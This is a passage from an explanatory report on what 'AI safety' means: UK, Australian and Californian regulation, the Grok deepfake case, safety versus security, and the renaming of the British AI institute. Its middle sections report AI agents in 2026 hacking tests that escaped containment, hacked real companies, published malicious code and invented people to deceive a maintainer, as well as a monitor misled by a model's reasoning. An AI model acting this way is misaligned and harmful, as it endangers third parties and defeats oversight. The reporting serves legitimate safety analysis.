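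The duties are quite similar to the work of a trust and safety team. Ofcom lists risk assessments, proportionate measures to reduce the risks, and an easy way for users to report posts. Its draft codes added a content moderation function and a named person accountable for compliance. Assessing a risk and then reducing it also resembles safety engineering, although much of the harm here comes from what people read and see.

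Ofcom judges a company's systems, not individual posts. In a statement quoted in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, it said it was "not a censor" and did not tell platforms which posts to take down. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By early 2026 it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

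There is little sign so far that children's exposure to harmful material has fallen. *The Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a House of Lords hearing in November 2026 at which the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report. The report found no significant change in children's exposure nine months after the duties to protect them began. Nine months is a short time, and Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully in force only by mid-2027.

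Australia created its eSafety Commissioner in 2015 to protect children online, and later extended the office's role to cover adults. Unlike Ofcom, the commissioner can order a company to remove a particular item, such as an intimate image posted without consent. The company usually has 24 hours to comply. The commissioner also registers codes that industry bodies draft. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of AI companion chatbots to protect children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages self-harm.

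### Private conversations with a chatbot

The British Act has no category for chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot writes.

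Suppose a 14-year-old reads a page of text that encourages an eating disorder, which is one of the kinds of content from which companies must protect children. Whether the children's safety duties apply depends on how the text reached her:

| How she came across the text | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Another user wrote it and posted it on a forum | Yes |
| A chatbot wrote it and another user posted it on a forum | Yes |
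| A chatbot found it by searching several websites | Yes |
| A chatbot wrote it for her in a private conversation, without searching | No |

The child reads the same words each time, but the private conversation may well be the most dangerous case, because the chatbot can adapt its advice to her and continue every night. It is also the hardest for a trust and safety team to notice. On a forum, other users can report the post, but in a private conversation only the child sees the advice. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the children's rights campaigner Baroness Kidron complained that a child entrapped by a chatbot has nowhere to turn. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police have no perpetrator to pursue because a chatbot is not a person.

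The gap affects many children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that some children and adults use them for companionship.

### Grok and the undressed images

The distinction between sharing an image and making one became a public issue through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and website, and an account on Musk's social network, X, where users can ask it for pictures. In late 2025 people began asking it to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. This led to a "deluge" of such images on X, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

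Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of these images spreading and to remove them quickly. The European Commission and Britain's privacy regulator opened their own investigations within weeks.

Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. If a user gave Grok the same photograph and instruction on X and in the standalone service, only the picture on X would come under the duties on illegal content. Ofcom could still ask whether xAI was publishing pornography without proper age checks, but that rule protects children who might see the pictures, not the women shown in them.

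X initially held users responsible. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Social networks usually take this position, but it is less convincing from X, whose sister company built Grok and could have trained it to refuse. In *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou examined 75 public documents about safety from three AI companies and found a similar pattern. The documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments, and left accountability unclear.

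X then limited image creation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports. This probably reduced the number of images and made the people who requested them easier to identify, but it did not make any image less harmful to the person in it.

The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. By then X had changed its systems to block pornography for under-18s and users of unverified age, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Separately, X had met its targets for reviewing reports of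 suspected hate and terrorist content faster, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well X removed such content.

A trust and safety team would say the failure was that abusive images spread, while an AI developer would more naturally say that the model should have refused to generate them. These views suggest different remedies. Faster removal helps once an image is public, while refusal also protects people depicted in images that would never have left a private chat.

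### What Britain changed in 2026

In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close what he called a "legal loophole" and bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content, as DW reported. The House of Lords wanted to go further and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

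The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, mostly follows the government's approach. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes three changes that matter for AI:

- **Removal:** platforms must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a valid report about it.
- **Tools:** making, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images is now a crime. The offence concerns the tool itself, even if nobody has shared a picture from it.
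- **Chatbots:** ministers may amend the Online Safety Act to cover "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content.

The third change creates a power but does not yet impose a duty. Kidron objected that the government's amendment did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. A chatbot that coaches a 14-year-old through an extreme diet may not be breaking any criminal law, so the new power might not protect the child.

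Another Act of the same date may do so, since it lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services or features. The government had consulted on minimum ages and time limits for chatbots, and ministers later announced a ban on social media for under-16s, due in spring 2027. Just before the announcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that ministers were expected to include curbs on chatbots.

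In November, Ofcom published stronger requirements for platforms on child sexual abuse material. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes the change to AI's role in spreading such material.

British ministers now use "safety" for all of this and for frontier models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech in October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, moved from fake intimate images and the social media ban to superintelligence and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. He called "the safety of the British public" a non-negotiable priority.

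The legal protections are much less even than the speech suggests. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on "AI safety and security" that is mainly about frontier models. It lists ten gaps in the British rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system. Platforms in Britain have a deadline for removing an intimate image, but the committee found no equivalent obligation on developers to tell the government if a model breaks out of a test environment.

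### Two California laws

California passed separate laws for the two kinds of danger in autumn 2025, and the governor signed them two weeks apart. Senate Bill 243 protects people who talk to companion chatbots. Senate Bill 53 addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the governor's office called it "frontier AI safety legislation", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

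The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition excludes bots used only for customer service and similar purposes. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives could well qualify. The operator must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, in addition to any product liability claim.

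According to the official summary, SB 243 aims to make these platforms "safer for users". But the binding text contains the word "safety" only in the title of another law, the Health and Safety Code.

SB 53 uses the word as part of a defined term, "critical safety incident". Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
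2. A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
3. Developers lose control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

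| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of companion chatbots | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What they report | How often they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures on suicidal thoughts | Each critical safety incident; the largest developers also summarise catastrophic risks from using their models internally |
| To whom | Office of Suicide Prevention | Office of Emergency Services |
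| When | Once a year, from July 2027 | Within 15 days of discovering an incident; summaries normally every three months |
| What the public sees | Data from the reports | A yearly anonymised overview, from 2027 |

If an incident covered by SB 53 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police.

Suppose a 15-year-old kills herself after a companion chatbot running on a frontier model encouraged her to over months of conversations. Neither law would normally require a report of her death. One death is too few to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, nobody stole the model, and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a lawyer might argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but a chatbot that its makers tuned to be agreeable is a poor example. Sixty such deaths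 in separate conversations would probably not count as a catastrophe either, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident.

California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have shown users. The report may include "only" the items the law lists, and deaths are not among them. The referral count is also ambiguous, since a doubling could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting them. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required independent audits and more useful figures, including how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, but the final law dropped both requirements.

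If a frontier model disables part of its developer's monitoring and conceals this, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, the developer must report it within 15 days, even if nobody has been hurt. That is reasonable for a law about disasters, because warnings need to come before anyone dies. But a parent who heard that California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" would probably expect the girl's death to be one.

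### Child safety in American politics

The difference between the two laws matters because American politicians have repeatedly offered to protect one kind of law and not the other. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A Senate compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, one of the two senators behind it, withdrew her support, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

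President Trump revived the idea in an executive order in December 2025. The order asked officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but told them not to propose overriding child safety protections. That exception would probably protect SB 243, but SB 53 could still be overridden, even though it is the law with the word "safety" in its central definition.

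Ballot campaigns also use "safe" to mean safe for children. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure into one called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included age checks and parental controls. People who support the measure probably want to protect children from chatbots, but their support is little evidence of what they think about biological weapons or loss of control of AI.

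### Shared work and competing priorities

Keeping the two kinds of work together has practical benefits. The same refusal training serves both, and a developer can run classifiers on both kinds of request, investigate suspicious accounts and ban the people behind them. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, works on both child exploitation and misuse that could lead to mass harm. People who have spent years watching abusers adapt to new rules also know things about determined users that a machine learning researcher may not.

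Child protection also gives legislators a reason to act that voters easily understand. After the Grok images, the British government went from describing a loophole to legislating on it in about three months. But the resulting powers cover illegal content, and public concern about that danger does not automatically lead to rules for frontier models. Half a year later, the Commons committee was still listing basic gaps in the rules for those models.

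A joint team can also end up neglecting rare dangers. Suppose a company's model gives 10,000 abusive answers a month and one working recipe for a nerve agent. If managers judge the safety team by the total number of harmful answers, halving the abuse lowers the total by 5,000, while blocking the recipe lowers it by one. A company that cares mainly about catastrophe can make the opposite mistake and neglect a teenager in distress, whose case falls below every threshold in its risk framework. Separate targets would help with both problems, and they don't require separate teams.

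Musk said that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. This is a very weak defence of sexual images of children, which are a crime to possess in Britain even if they are artificial. The charge of censorship is stronger against rules that restrict lawful material to protect children. In an article among Techdirt's *Online safety act stories*, Paige Collings and Jillian York argue that Britain's social media ban will make all users prove their age, and that no reliable method of doing so protects their privacy. They add that teenagers will lose educational videos and contact with distant friends.

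Regulators with more power face stronger objections. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them only for users in Australia, and a federal court declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide them worldwide. The commissioner could not have answered, as Ofcom does, that it doesn't order companies to remove particular posts.

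Calling all of this "AI safety" gives opponents of content moderation a reason to distrust work that has little to do with speech. The British institute that tests frontier models doesn't cover bias or free speech. These critics would also find little to object to in SB 53, which requires developers to publish their plans and report dangerous incidents but doesn't list any opinions or images that a model must refuse to produce. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

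## Where does safety end and security begin?

Engineers usually say that safety deals with unintended harm and security deals with deliberate attack. By that rule, much of what trust and safety teams do would count as security, because they spend much of their time on people who mean harm, such as fraudsters and child abusers. The rule works well for most machines but is harder to apply to AI. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told the models to attack those targets.

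### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing unintended harm to people, the environment or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. They define a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the hospital's assistant, those three properties mean that outsiders can't read the patient records, nobody can tamper with an order, and the assistant works when a doctor needs it.

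Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. Suppose a doctor orders 12 units of insulin, and the computer attaches a checksum, here the sum of the digits, 3. If noise turns the 12 into 17, the digits add up to 8 and the pharmacy's computer rejects the order. But an attacker who changes the order to 72 can also change the checksum to 9, and the pharmacy's computer accepts it. A common 32-bit checksum misses only about one random error in four billion, but it still gives no protection against an attacker who can recalculate it. To stop the attacker, the two computers need a code that depends on a secret key.

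A system can therefore do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. A self-driving car may rarely crash but be easy to hack, and a diagnostic system may protect patient records well but be less accurate for some groups of patients.

### Three meanings of security

In AI, security can mean protecting the system itself. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Poisoning, which means slipping false examples into the training data, can teach the model a wrong or hidden behaviour. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the model reads, like the white text that made the hospital's assistant send out its patient list. Developers now include AI models among the possible attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of model weights, the company's own models hacking their way out, and outside attacks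 that use misappropriated models.

Security can also mean protecting the world from people who misuse AI. Such misuse doesn't require a flaw in the system, and the victim may never have heard of the system. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not stop a fraudster with a paid subscription from asking the model to write convincing letters that claim to be from a bank.

National security means protecting a state against foreign powers, terrorists and other serious threats, so it depends on who has a capability as well as how they use it. If a model is excellent at finding flaws in software, a defence ministry might want the developer to keep the weights away from rival states but remove the model's refusals for the ministry's own hackers. That could improve the country's security while making foreign computer users less secure. If the developer refused to help anybody break into computers,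 it would protect those users but deny the ministry the help it wants.

### Misuse, jailbreaks and models that resist

Frontier developers usually classify misuse as a safety problem, but governments increasingly classify it as a security problem, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has "security" in its name. Lin and colleagues also treat deliberate misuse as a security matter, but their definition of AI security covers attacks on the system. A poisoner who gets instructions from a chatbot just by asking has not attacked the chatbot. The poisoner intended the harm but the developer did not, so whether the harm is unintended, and therefore a safety matter, depends on whose intention counts.

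Jailbreaks are attacks on a safety measure. Suppose a nurse pastes a long, garbled document into the assistant, which then answers a question it should refuse. A malicious user gets the same answer by garbling a request on purpose. By the intent rule, the nurse has found a safety flaw and the malicious user a security flaw, although one repair could fix both. Stopping attackers takes a more thorough repair, because they will keep trying new kinds of document until one works. For nurses, the developer can concentrate on the kinds that hospitals use.

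A model can also behave like an attacker when no person is attacking. If the hospital's assistant copies its access keys when technicians try to switch it off, the intent rule makes this a safety problem, because nobody wanted it to happen. But the technicians have to respond as a security team would, by cancelling the keys, cutting the assistant off from the network and searching the logs for anything else it did.

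### The 2026 test incidents

Testers often use "capture the flag" exercises to measure how well a model can hack. The model has to find hidden data on a simulated network. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in commercial products, because the filters would hide what the model can do. In 2026, models in several of these exercises attacked real organisations.

| Who ran the tests | Was the internet available? | Worst outcome |
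|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, but the models broke through the barrier | Models entered dozens of another company's servers |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | Supposed to be closed, but open by mistake | Models entered several organisations' systems |
| AISI | Yes, on purpose | A model tried to plant malicious code in public software |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. During training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other in an internal service for installing software, and found a way to reach the internet through it. In early July their activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and hacking tests resumed. An internal team had seen some of the notes in May, but the people who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the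 notes were.

Within days the agents had a new way to exchange notes. Many were stuck on a very hard test and started looking for answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke in using leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and obtained some private data. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Most agents already had the right answer, which was easy to work out from material online. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

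OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers everywhere use, hoping that the exercise's fictional company would install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems.
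- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

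In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. It also reported that the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when researchers restarted that run from earlier points.

AISI discovered its case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had never seen a model show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world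 without specific prompting.

### A breach, a testing failure and a misaligned model

This was a breach for Hugging Face, whose staff had detected the intruder and begun to contain it before OpenAI's team got in touch. OpenAI (2026) published its first announcement under the heading "Security". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event a "significant security incident". But in OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, called it evidence about how to solve "AI safety".

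Anthropic initially thought its incidents were closer to a testing failure than an alignment failure. In the exercise, the models were instructed to break into something, wrongly told that they had no internet access, and not told which systems were off limits. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly argues that OpenAI's case was more about failed containment than about an attacker.

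Six weeks later Anthropic changed its mind, concluding that the models had read the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also regretted having so confidently inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning.

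Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a similar experiment on AISI's case. They took the record up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the model's summary of its work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after sixteen edits, it attacked in every run of the simulation. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

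A misleading test can't fully explain these results, because the model had the relevant facts and could state them when asked. But the follow-up runs were simulations, and a model that recognises a simulation may take more risks than it would in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of the model and rewarded one of them for accepting failure on impossible tasks. Employees found the other version much more usable, so the company released that one. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks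 in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Each description of the events suggests a different remedy. According to Anthropic, its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had cut off its environment, but needed stronger barriers and models less inclined to break them. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had thought it unnecessary to tell them not to deceive people.

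These cases also show the limits of the intent rule. Under that rule, the attack on the maintainer was a safety failure, because no person at AISI meant to cause harm. But the maintainer faced a planned deception with false identities and needed the same caution as against a human criminal. The cases don't show models with long-term aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents came closer to having such aims, since some stopped working on their own task and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

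### Languages with one word for both

Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security. Translators normally choose the English word by subject, so China has a Food Safety Law, a Data Security Law and a National Security Law, all with *anquan* in their Chinese titles. For AI, the subject alone doesn't determine which word fits. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework on AI *anquan* with the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework". It covers both accidents and attacks, including flaws in computing infrastructure and supply chains.

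The same committee wrote requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Translators at Georgetown University called the 2024 version "Basic Safety Requirements", while the official English title of the national standard that followed in 2025 uses "basic security requirements". The requirements deal largely with training data and with what a chatbot may say, and their list of 31 risks includes discrimination and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Much of this is closer to content moderation than to preventing accidents or hacking, so neither title gives an English reader much idea of the contents.

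The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an interpreter has to choose between them even when the speaker did not. If a Chinese official calls for cooperation on AI *anquan* and the interpreter says "safety", an American delegate may think of loss of control when the official also had cyberattacks and political stability in mind. The ambiguity can also be useful, because the two sides can start talking without first agreeing on which danger they mean. But they could also sign a statement and later find that they had promised different things.

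German has the same ambiguity in *Sicherheit*, which appears in the words for both product safety and information security. Engineers often add a qualifier or borrow the English words. In the nuclear industry, where the difference between an accident and sabotage matters a great deal, German specialists use *Sicherheit* for protection against accidents and *Sicherung* for protection against theft and sabotage. Chinese nuclear documents similarly distinguish *anquan* from *anbao*. People who need the distinction can find words for it, but English speakers still use "safety" and "security" inconsistently despite having both words.

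### Average-case and worst-case thinking

Safety engineers usually estimate how often each kind of failure will happen and how much harm it will do. Security engineers ask what a determined opponent could achieve and assume somebody will try it. Both approaches are necessary because engineers who use only one will miss problems they would have found with the other.

The three incidents in Anthropic's first report involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That might be a low failure rate for a random fault, but these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the model kept looking for a way to reach its goal. An agent that searches like this is more likely to find an open connection than one that stumbles on it by chance. An average also doesn't show how risk varies by task. In OpenAI's case, the danger was concentrated in tasks that no model had solved,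 so a test with only easy tasks would have made the model look much safer.

AISI (2026) now takes a worst-case approach, holding that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the tests and changes to the tests themselves.

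A hospital can't apply that rule as strictly, because its assistant is useful only if it can place real orders. An order for ten times too much insulin may come from an authorised system and pass every access check. Worst-case thinking also does little to help set priorities. If the hospital can afford either a better dose check or a better email filter, it needs to estimate which would prevent more harm. Defences can also have drawbacks, such as the extra mistakes that robust image classifiers make on ordinary pictures.

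A model needs to behave well even when the barriers around it are good, because barriers can have unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic wants its models to behave properly even when other protections fail. A model's misbehaviour can also weaken those protections. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews records after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated as true the model's written statement that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the inputs and actions, it flagged about half.

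Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In the research model's case, the monitor issued an alert mainly because the model's written reasoning had identified the harm.

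## Why did governments drop "safety" from the names of their AI institutes?

The British institute whose test agents tried to plant malicious code in public software was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security". The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and the international network that connects such bodies dropped "Safety" from its name that December. The official reasons differed each time. Britain's are the easiest to check because its institute has published enough work to compare with its new name.

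### The British institute before 2025

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the institute in November 2023. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. That range was about as broad as the one in the government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. In early 2025 the institute's remit still covered AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures, as well as crime and security.

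According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the institute's work on society had included looking at whether AI could manipulate public opinion and whether it could reinforce bias when transport or emergency services use it. The institute had also invited grant applications on these topics.

The second kind of bias can kill people. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and the system learned from old records in which callers with strong accents waited longer. It would then give new callers with strong accents lower priority, and some would die of treatable heart attacks, even though nobody attacked the system and it produced no offensive content.

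Still, bias was probably a small part of the institute's work. Its first detailed test results, from May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous tasks and jailbreaks, but not bias.

### Kyle's reasons for the change

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

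Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

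Child sexual abuse is an odd item on a security list, since it is one of the main concerns of trust and safety teams. Kyle could include it because the list is organised around crime. Discrimination by a machine can do serious harm, but it is usually not a crime and can happen without anyone intending it.

Kyle's letter also cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government could not ignore those risks, although nobody yet knew their full extent. This fear of loss of control was the original subject of "AI safety", and it remained in the institute's remit after the name change.

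In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the institute, or with the grants for research on bias. At the announcement Kyle had also promised a "renewed focus" on security, which implies that the focus had moved. The institute gave up nothing by excluding freedom of speech from its remit, because it tested models and had no power over what anybody published.

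### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for an "expansive" definition of safety in 2023, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of its AI institute. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether anyone else would now deal with bias, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Birtwistle thought inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that if the government stopped examining what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide instead.

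Kyle answered that the department was handling bias elsewhere, through a competition that funds ways of reducing discrimination and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that an organisation's AI systems are fit to use. This is a reasonable answer for the ambulance service, because its bias came from its own records and an assurance firm could find it by testing the finished system. But if the fault lay in a frontier model that hundreds of services had bought, each would have to discover it separately. The institute tests such models before release and could have found the fault once for all of them.

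The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, thought the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed that the government was turning to the military use of frontier models. These models have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned against using superficial checks "under the banner of security" to approve such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf said evaluation had to be independent and protected from partnerships with industry.

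Birtwistle thought the institute would now examine too few harms. Khlaaf's warning would apply even if the government was right to focus on security, because a tester that depends on the companies it tests may be too lenient on security too.

### What stopped, continued and grew

The institute has largely continued to work on safety since February 2025, but some things have changed, despite the claim that nothing would.

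| Subject | Before the renaming | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | In the remit, with grants on offer | Outside the institute's focus |
| Persuasion and misinformation | In the remit, with grants on offer | Continued, with very large experiments |
| Weapons and hacking | Regular tests of new models | Continued |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Crime in general was in the remit | Grew, with a dedicated team |
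| Alignment and loss of control | In the remit | Grew, with a research fund and studies of real incidents |

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025 covered human influence, societal resilience, alignment, and methods for controlling models that may not be aligned. Later that year, researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with chatbots. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the experiments were in effect research on misinformation.

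In December 2025 the institute reported that about a third of people in a British survey had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year. Attachment to a chatbot is hardly a security matter in itself, though a foreign power could exploit it. Fearnley and Habli had counted such psychological concerns among the newer additions to "safety".

The letter and later events showed that the institute was still focusing on loss of control. Meyer had reported that it no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", which was a fair reading of the government's announcement at the time. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended. In 2026 its researchers studied Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer.

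The new name may not have caused any of this growth. The institute was fifteen months old when Kyle renamed it, and models were becoming much better at acting on their own, so it would probably have done more work on loss of control in any case. Kyle announced the end of the institute's work on bias, so that change is easier to attribute to the February 2025 decision.

By November 2026, the institute's admirers were judging it mainly as a testing body. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with providing testing software that institutes in several other countries now use. They also want it to support Britain's private assurance firms, but say this would require a political decision to widen its mandate beyond security research.

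### The American centre

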